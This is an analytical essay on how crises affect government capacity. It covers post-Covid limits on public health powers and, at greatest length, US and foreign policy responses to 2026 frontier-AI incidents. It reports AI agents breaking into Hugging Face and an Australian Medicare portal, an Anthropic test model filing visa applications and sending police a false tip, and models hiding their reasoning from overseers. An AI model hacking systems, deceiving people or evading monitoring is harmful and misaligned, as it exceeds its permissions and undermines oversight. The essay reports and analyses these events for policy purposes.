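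Utah and Kansas made their changes in 2025, so the reaction lasted well beyond the pandemic. The Kansas legislature overrode the governor's veto, but the state's health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine. ASTHO points out that a power removed at one level of government may survive at another.

Idaho went furthest in 2025 with its Medical Freedom Act, which forbids businesses, schools and government bodies from requiring most medical interventions. It also stops schools from sending healthy pupils home during an outbreak because they are unvaccinated. The act therefore reduces the government's role in some ways but also uses the state's authority to restrict what private employers can require of their staff.

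Supporters of these laws have a reasonable argument. James Hodge, a professor of public health law, told NPR that some of the changes make officials more accountable for their most restrictive measures. If people obey an order more readily because elected politicians approved it, a state could give up some legal authority and gain legitimacy. Mann's observation that wartime Britain mobilised its society well with little despotic power is consistent with this. The argument works for a restriction that will last three months, but less well for a quarantine that must begin immediately, and it cannot justify an outright ban on a measure that a future disease might require.

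Courts also narrowed health officials' powers. The supreme courts of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin ruled that health orders exceeded the authority legislatures had granted, according to *Reclaiming Public Health Authority*. The US Supreme Court blocked some federal measures under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Court has since used the doctrine and its pandemic rulings against environmental rules. An agency that had no part in the pandemic could face the same objection if it tried to control AI under a statute written decades ago.

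### Effects on later outbreaks

The harm these laws have done is much harder to measure than their number. In *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025), the epidemiologist Jay Varma predicts that the state may struggle to control tuberculosis and measles. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) predicts that many of the new state laws will hamper everyday health work and the response to future pandemics. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) quotes experts who expect a weaker response to diseases such as Ebola, but it doesn't cite a case in which a new law made an outbreak worse.

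Confusion over who holds authority is the best-documented effect. Montana took rulemaking away from local health boards in 2021 and gave elected leaders the final say. A year later, local bodies were still fighting over who was in charge, as Houghton (2022) reported in *A year in, Montana's rolled-back public health powers leave some areas in limbo*. Some officials also hesitate to use the powers they still have, according to NPR, so changes in statute may understate how much authority has been lost in practice.

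Ohio's 2021 law limiting local health boards' power to isolate and quarantine people had an early test when measles broke out around Columbus in late 2022. Eighty-five children caught it before the outbreak ended in February 2023. It is not known whether the old powers would have reduced that number.

*Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* reports that in early 2025, officials in West Texas recommended that schools ask pupils without proof of immunity to stay at home for 21 days after exposure to measles. Texas still had this useful tool, but Idaho's schools could not have sent healthy children home on those grounds. The Texas policy did not cover home-schooled children or some private schools. Of the first 207 people with confirmed measles in the outbreak, 201 had no record of vaccination or an unknown status.

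Falling vaccination may have done more damage so far than the loss of emergency powers. Coverage among American kindergarteners fell after Covid-19, according to *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage*, and measles coverage has settled at about 92 to 93%, below the 95% needed to stop the disease from spreading. States with more exemptions from school vaccination rules tend to have lower coverage. The decline fits the finding that epidemics make people warier of vaccines, though some communities had low coverage long before the pandemic.

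### A ratchet in reverse

Ending a mask mandate was ordinary retrenchment, since the state gave up a power it had started using in 2020. But states that limited quarantine gave up a power that health boards had held for generations. Those states came out of the crisis with less legal authority than they had before, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect.

Higgs's argument about visible costs partly explains why health powers fared differently from sanctions and secret surveillance, since school closures were obvious to parents. Health powers also had few organised defenders, because nobody's income depended on a county's right to impose quarantine.

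The visible burden of restrictions can't fully explain why legislatures removed health officials' powers. Democratic-led states generally kept restrictions longer, so their residents had more to resent, yet most of these states left the powers intact. Legislatures removed them mainly where the governing party had come to blame the restrictions more than the virus.

Earlier epidemics had the opposite result. During and after the 1918 influenza, state and local health boards quarrelled over who was in charge, and many states responded by moving more powers to statewide officials, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021). These states treated the problem as one of poor organisation.

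New York reacted similarly to two large measles outbreaks shortly before Covid-19. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* describes how the state legislature abolished non-medical exemptions from school vaccination rules in June 2019, with immediate effect. Most parents had already vaccinated their children, so they lost nothing, and the outbreaks gave them a reason to worry. The burden fell on the minority who had refused. If New York had closed every school for a year to stop measles, the politics would probably have been very different.

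### Trust in 2025 and 2026

Few Americans trust their federal government, but Covid-19 doesn't seem to be the reason. In September 2025, 17% told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. That is close to the lowest level since pollsters began asking in 1958, but Pew had found the same 17% in 2019, before the pandemic.

The total also obscures large, opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans. Between 2024 and 2025, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. People were largely reporting whether their own party was in power, so an agency that needs the public's cooperation for decades can't rely on that kind of trust.

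Confidence in scientists is much higher, but the pandemic does seem to have lowered it. Pew found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, compared with 73% in 2023 and 77% in October 2025. Confidence dropped by about 20 points among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. Eichengreen and colleagues correctly predicted in 2020 that scientists' reputation would suffer, but their theory concerns people's age during an epidemic, which can't explain the split between parties.

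In September 2023, 63% of Americans told the health research organisation KFF that they trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. By January 2026, only 47% did. Many Republicans had turned against the agency during the pandemic. Much of the more recent fall came from Democrats, after the Trump administration replaced the agency's leaders and changed its vaccine advice. An agency can therefore lose one party's trust during a crisis and the other's later, when politicians try to correct what they think it did wrong.

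### Distrust of firms and distrust of the state

People who lose trust may still want more government. The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found in 2010 that countries where people trust one another less tend to have more regulation, and that people in those countries wanted more of it even when they thought their officials were corrupt. Someone who expects a factory to poison the river may prefer a corrupt inspector to none. The correlation can't establish which came first, since heavy and corrupt regulation may itself make people distrust business.

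What people want after a crisis depends mostly on what they blame for it.

| Object of blame | Likely demand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A company | More power over the industry | Elixir poisonings, 1937 |
| A regulator too close to its industry | A more independent regulator | Fukushima, 2011 |
| The government's own restrictions | Less power for officials | Covid-19 |

When a company's product causes harm, blame tends to fall on the company if the regulator can show that it lacked the power to prevent the harm, as the FDA could in 1937. A regulator can't make this defense if it had the power and failed to use it.

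People who distrust a regulator may still want somebody to do its job. Japan's old nuclear agency had lost all credibility, but people feared reactors more than they resented inspections, and parliament replaced it with a stronger agency. After Covid-19, many Americans objected to the job itself and didn't want even a more independent body to close their schools. Trust in the regulator was low in both cases, so low trust alone can't predict whether a legislature will strengthen or weaken regulation.

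After the financial crisis of 2008, people blamed both the banks and the government. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a short article by the researchers who did the election study, suggests that voters may excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but see a banking crash as the result of bad policy and favouritism. They then watch the government rescue the banks. In the United States, the resulting anger helped produce both the consumer bureau, which expanded the government's powers, and the Tea Party, a conservative movement that wanted a smaller government.

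An AI accident could also either expand or erode a government's capacity to regulate AI. If a company released a system it knew was dangerous, voters would probably want more government control over the industry, as many already tell pollsters they do. A precautionary shutdown would be riskier for the regulator. If officials switched off AI services that hospitals and small businesses relied on, and no catastrophe followed, they might have prevented one but could seldom prove it, and everyone who had lost work or money would know to blame them. The officials would be in a stronger position if they set an end date and showed the public the evidence for the shutdown before political parties took sides.

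## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 governments faced their first serious incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April the AI company Anthropic announced a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessors, and let only selected organisations use it. In July an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. By December, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also hacked into outside systems.

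Some researchers call incidents like these warning shots because they do limited harm but could persuade people to act against a greater danger. Incidents this small were unlikely to exhaust a government, so they mainly test the reform argument that exposing a danger leads to stronger oversight.

### The starting position

The American government began 2026 with fewer people to handle such incidents than it had two years earlier. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. They left because the Trump administration wanted a smaller agency and resented CISA's earlier work against election misinformation, not because a crisis had worn them out.

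In January 2025 the administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated serious hacks much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. The board was then studying how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. After the Hugging Face breach, the country had no standing body to investigate, and the public depended largely on the companies' own accounts. Balleisen proposed a permanent crisis investigator for such situations.

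The main federal body for testing frontier AI was a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre had no power to demand models for testing, so it relied on companies to share them.

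### The June order

Trump first responded to the hacking threat with an executive order, which directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress. He planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump Signs Executive Order*. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from industry leaders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version without a ceremony. In Coffee's account of financial regulation, lobbyists weaken a reform after the public loses interest, but here they seem to have weakened it before it began.

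Under the order, the National Security Agency runs secret tests of how well AI models can hack. A company with a powerful enough model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, list other measures, including a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and an instruction to prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

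Lawyers disagreed with the White House about how important the order was. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the secret tests and the review period as significant new institutions, even though companies may refuse to take part. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, and called such oversight government overreach in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

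Both descriptions are partly true. The order probably adds expertise, because officials who examine a model for a month before anyone else can use it will learn a good deal about it. But it adds no legal authority, so it would not let them stop the release even if the tests revealed something alarming.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It then showed an outline to a handful of technology companies and kept the rest from the public. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass them and a hacker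 could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the rules for taking part secret, since people can't judge whether a review process is fair without knowing what it is.

### Many bills and no agreement

Members of Congress responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, though some were meant to help the industry grow.

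The main safety proposals differed in what they would require and who would be in charge. The table draws on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), and Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026).

| Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat), House | Large developers publish safety plans; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
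| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican), House | Powerful models must have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control |
| Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Models must have a "kill switch" that the companies control |
| Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | AI firms owe a duty of care; the government can block unsafe models; federal law overrides state AI laws |

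Congress had many proposals ready in September, but support was split among them and none had the votes to pass. Drug safety campaigners had a simpler task in 1937 because they already had one bill to amend.

The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar looked the most promising, partly because Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it within a week. According to LaCasse's summary of that article, their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that a race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. The breach two months earlier had not produced a deal. Perhaps an insider's resignation was easier to understand than an attack on a company most voters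 had never heard of.

OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Companies often want one federal law to replace differing state laws, and senators disagreed about whether to do this. Roll Call reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

Trump opposed regulation altogether. He called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. Some Republicans disagreed. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules.

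By 16 September Everett and Gold judged that there was essentially no chance left of passing a law before November's midterm elections. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar admitted that their talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The momentum had lasted less than three weeks. This fits the prediction that politicians would take sides over an accident with a domestic technology, except that the split was partly within the Republican party as well as between the parties.

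### A voluntary accord

On the day Cruz and Klobuchar's admission became public, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord left open whether the promises would later become law. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

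Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and his vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord was an alternative to the bills in Congress, and it may have made them less likely to pass because reluctant members could cite it as a reason not to support them.

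Self-policing can work, as the nuclear industry's inspection institute showed after Three Mile Island, but that institute had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. No American regulator clearly has the power to shut down an AI model. The accord also lets each company hire its own auditor, as Enron did, which gives the auditor a reason to keep a valuable client happy.

In early October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to oversee his AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and a Pentagon undersecretary.

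In the first case, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filled in 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. Officials had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia also reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the task force announced that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement gave no penalty for companies that stayed silent.

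The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Its leaders commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures.

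The September accord had contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
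| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The promised controls address the problem. The White House aims to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

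The companies may well comply anyway, since they want the government's contracts and goodwill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring a licence for every advanced model would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Informal pressure works quickly and can change as the government learns. But it depends on what the president wants, and a company that has offended the White House may not get the same treatment as one that hasn't. The consumer bureau's history suggests what could happen under a president with other priorities, and informal pressure lacks even the statute that the bureau had.

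### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, did have legal powers it could use. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission had begun the inquiry in the summer and reportedly wanted documents about incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

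If a company ignores a subpoena, the commission can ask a court to enforce it. The inquiry may therefore give the government information that companies can choose not to share under the accord. The inquiry also needed no new law, which partly explains why it started within months.

The commission can act if a company told customers a model was safe when it knew otherwise. It would have a harder case against a company that released a dangerous model but made no false promises. The commission's independence is also doubtful. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that negotiates with the companies under investigation.

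### What happened to CAISSI

If the incidents had strengthened the government's own ability to judge AI, the improvement would probably show at CAISSI, the US centre for AI safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, describes a centre in poor condition. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while the companies it tests are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment.

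In April the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has done both jobs. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

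Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, which benefited from direct access to Roosevelt, is a respectable precedent for the second view. But Bush's scientists were building radar and weapons, and the armed forces could see whether those worked. A testing centre mainly produces judgments that other people have to trust. If it reports to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable result reflects the model or politics. There is also no sign so far of the extra money.

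The incidents did not cause all of the centre's troubles. Its first director lost his job before the Hugging Face breach, and its budget was small from the start. Its troubles resemble the consumer bureau's more than those of an exhausted health department. The incidents did not reverse these problems, even though members of Congress and the leading AI company asked for a stronger centre.

### Congress after the midterms

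The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of Congress from January, and several proposals followed within weeks. On 18 November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a bill that would create a body to review cyber and AI incidents and introduce safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use. The body would in effect replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the administration had dismissed less than two years earlier. Congress did something similar for FEMA after Hurricane Katrina.

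The next day, 26 members of the House launched an AI safety caucus, an informal group that will invite experts to brief members and will promote bipartisan bills. Seven of the founders are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. A caucus has no legal powers, but this one might add some expertise, because few members of Congress know much about AI and those outside the relevant committees have little help.

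Also on 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, lists compulsory safety plans and incident reports, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stronger rules.

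By 4 December the sponsors had a discussion draft, which competed with two other bills. Hashim and colleagues compare the three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
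| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI that does AI research. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly.

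The delay looks more reasonable from the regulator's side. A $10 million testing centre without a permanent director could not put qualified evaluators inside every leading AI company next spring. Training takes years, as Britain's safety inspectorate found. If the new powers took effect before the centre had trained enough staff, officials would have to approve models they didn't understand or block them without good reasons. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the centre money to hire before the rest of the law takes effect.

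None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, although the September versions of both the leading House bill and the Senate draft would have. Hashim sees this as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change may be partly because the September proposals had prominent Republican sponsors, while the December bills have one Republican among them. Trump could also veto whatever passes.

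The parties also disagree about whether the law has a gap. At a House hearing on 2 December (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026), Democrats promised investigations and new rules. Republicans replied that the government should first use existing laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then.

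The hacking law is a poor example for the Republicans' case, because it generally requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the incidents no person had asked the agent to break into anything. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner pointed to a similar gap to argue for a stronger law, and AI reformers could do the same. Senator Hawley has already suggested changing the hacking law so that developers are criminally liable for what their agents do.

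Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, offered the committee a better argument for relying on existing law. He said the breaches came from human decisions, since people designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs. Courts could therefore hold companies responsible for failing to take reasonable care. Liability might compensate a company whose systems an agent had damaged, but it would do less to prevent a much larger accident, because no AI company could pay for a catastrophe.

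### What voters want

Public worry about AI predates the incidents. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. That same year, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. No disaster had prompted these answers, so high support for regulation in late 2026 doesn't prove that the incidents changed many minds.

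The incidents may have made AI more important to voters. In midterm polling cited by the founders of the House caucus, more than half of voters considered AI a major issue, and 43% trusted neither party to manage it, though the founders had an obvious reason to choose striking figures. A poll for the newsletter Transformer also found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down, according to Hashim and colleagues.

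Johnson notes that opposition to AI featured prominently in both parties' midterm campaigns. It probably wasn't the main reason for the result, since the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election. Much of the anger was about data centres, which people blame for higher electricity prices. Trump said the companies that signed the accord would give more money to local schools or help with energy costs. That might satisfy voters who mainly object to their electricity bills, even if no one tests any AI models.

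With 43% trusting neither party, support for controlling AI isn't yet tied to one party, and an agency could still win acceptance from both. The CDC had a similar opportunity before 2020. If Democrats pass a law in 2027 over nearly unanimous Republican opposition, they would gain legal authority but might weaken the new regulator's legitimacy.

### California's audit laws

California acted before Congress did. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed two laws that, unlike the White House accord, set up public oversight of the organisations that assess and audit AI. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency, by January 2028, to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and forbids unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers, as LaCasse explains.

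Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. The timing fits Kingdon's theory, because the proposals were ready when the public became alarmed. It also makes the effect of the incidents hard to measure, since California might have passed the laws anyway. After Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the state had already passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents. The new laws still leave out the 2024 bill's requirement for a "kill switch".

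The audit laws give California more legal authority, but private organisations will supply much of the expertise. The value of the audits will depend on which organisations the state approves, who pays them and whether they can give a bad report without losing too much business. Most of this won't be clear until 2028 or later. The companies that signed the accord will hire their auditors at least two years before California's register has to open.

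### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain's strength is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023. The institute has about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison is right, and it still publishes research. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. But the institute isn't a regulator and can't order a company to change a model.

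The British government has been slow to add legal powers. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November Burnham said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human control. Negotiating first is defensible because most of the leading AI companies are American, but the interest created by the incidents may fade before the negotiations finish.

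In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November his government was planning tighter rules. Australian politicians may find it easier than American ones to agree on strict rules because a foreign company caused the harm. The three-month delay also shows why reporting requirements matter, since a government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about.

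The European Union already had a law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are much stronger than any the American government gained in 2026, and no AI disaster preceded them. But in 2025, before the incidents, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

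During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Trump played down the agreement a few days later and asked why he would want to cooperate when America was leading.

### Scoring the responses

The table scores each response against the situation at the start of 2026. "Up" and "down" mean that a change has happened or that a law now requires it, so proposals count as "same". The scores are judgments, and those for legitimacy are the least certain because there is no survey of whether AI companies and the public accept these particular bodies.

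| Response | Legal authority | Expertise | Resources | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and testing framework | Same | Up | Unclear | Same | Unclear |
| Accord and task force | Same | Unclear | Same | Down | Unclear |
| FTC inquiries | Same | Up | Same | Unclear | Unclear |
| Changes at CAISSI | Same | Down | Same | Down | Down |
| Bills and caucus in Congress | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
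| California's audit laws | Up | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| British committee and G20 plan | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Australian plans | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| EU's powers over AI models | Up | Unclear | Unclear | Same | Unclear |

The accord scores "down" for independence because the officials who are supposed to watch the companies also set the terms with them in private. A defender could say that early nuclear and aviation officials also worked closely with industry. The FTC's "up" for expertise assumes that its staff can understand what they obtain and will share it with people who test models.

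In 2026 the US federal government became better informed about frontier AI in some respects, but its specialist centre became weaker, and the government gained no new statutory power to stop a dangerous model. The argument that crises expand state capacity predicts larger gains than these, at least eventually. The year also gives little support to the argument that crises erode capacity, because the losses at CISA and CAISI came mostly from decisions unrelated to the incidents.

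### A small shock and a short time

Congress has had only five months to respond to the Hugging Face breach. The fastest earlier reforms, which followed the elixir poisonings and the anthrax letters, took eight months to become law. In December 1937, Congress had a promising proposal in response to the elixir poisonings but had not yet passed a law.

The breaches and false applications also did little harm. They caused no known deaths, and most people's lives went on as before. They are therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if an AI system shut down a power grid, which would create far more demand for action and do far more damage to the government itself.

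The United States is also only one case, and its president opposed regulating AI before the incidents began. Another president might have signed a law by now, or might have done less than Trump. In June, Trump denied that he was overseeing AI models, but in October he had his officials tell companies that reporting was "not optional". That change is modest, but it is hard to explain without the incidents.

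Some better evidence will arrive soon. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The companies should have hired their auditors by then. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February, and its recommendations will show whether the administration still thinks voluntary promises are enough.

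## How governments might respond to a larger AI shock

Researchers and campaigners have argued for years about how governments would respond to an AI disaster that killed hundreds of people. They mostly discuss it as a "warning shot", and disagree about whether such a limited disaster would persuade governments to control more dangerous systems and whether one will come in time.

### Why a disaster might bring reform

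Some people expect warning shots to help because politicians seldom restrict a profitable industry on the basis of a forecast. Politicians can respond to a failure that has already happened without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control, so a disaster could win support for restrictions from people who find that larger danger far-fetched.

In a seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who thought AI was very risky were more likely to want regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no difference. A disaster that made AI seem riskier might therefore raise support for regulation in every party. But the survey only compares people with one another, so it can't show that opinions would change this way, and Americans split by party over Covid-19 within months.

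The hopeful view also depends on a smaller failure coming before a catastrophe. Early writers on AI safety often assumed there would be no such failure, because a system would go from seeming harmless to being unstoppable. That assumption now looks less certain. Models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and companies replace them often, so a system with aims of its own might act too early and get caught.

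Several researchers thought the Hugging Face breach was a failure of this kind. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, as saying the breach should make people take loss of control seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubted that the breach would produce regulation by itself, but thought it would add to the alarm because it came only months after Anthropic's hacking model. Similarly, Congress created the new aviation agency only after a third collision.

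Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make the fullest case that prepared people can use a crisis to advance AI governance. They think rivalry between the United States and China, and the wealth of AI companies, make a binding international agreement close to impossible in normal times. A crisis, they argue, shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one government or company to block them. In their reading of history, crises usually produce some kind of governance, but its quality depends on the institutions and technical work that existed beforehand.

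### Why it might teach nothing, or the wrong lesson

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue against waiting for a warning shot, because an event persuades only people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive care equipment decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, campaigners have to teach the public about the danger now, whether or not a disaster is coming.

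*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes several recent AI incidents that most people ignored. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a single hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and stole hundreds of millions of records. The Hugging Face breach did less damage but got far more attention.

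The essay suggests that the breach got attention partly because AI companies announced it themselves and stressed that it mattered. The breach also had an American victim and no human attacker, so it is hard to be sure that the companies' announcement contributed. If it did, the companies with the most to lose from regulation strongly influence which incidents are treated as warnings.

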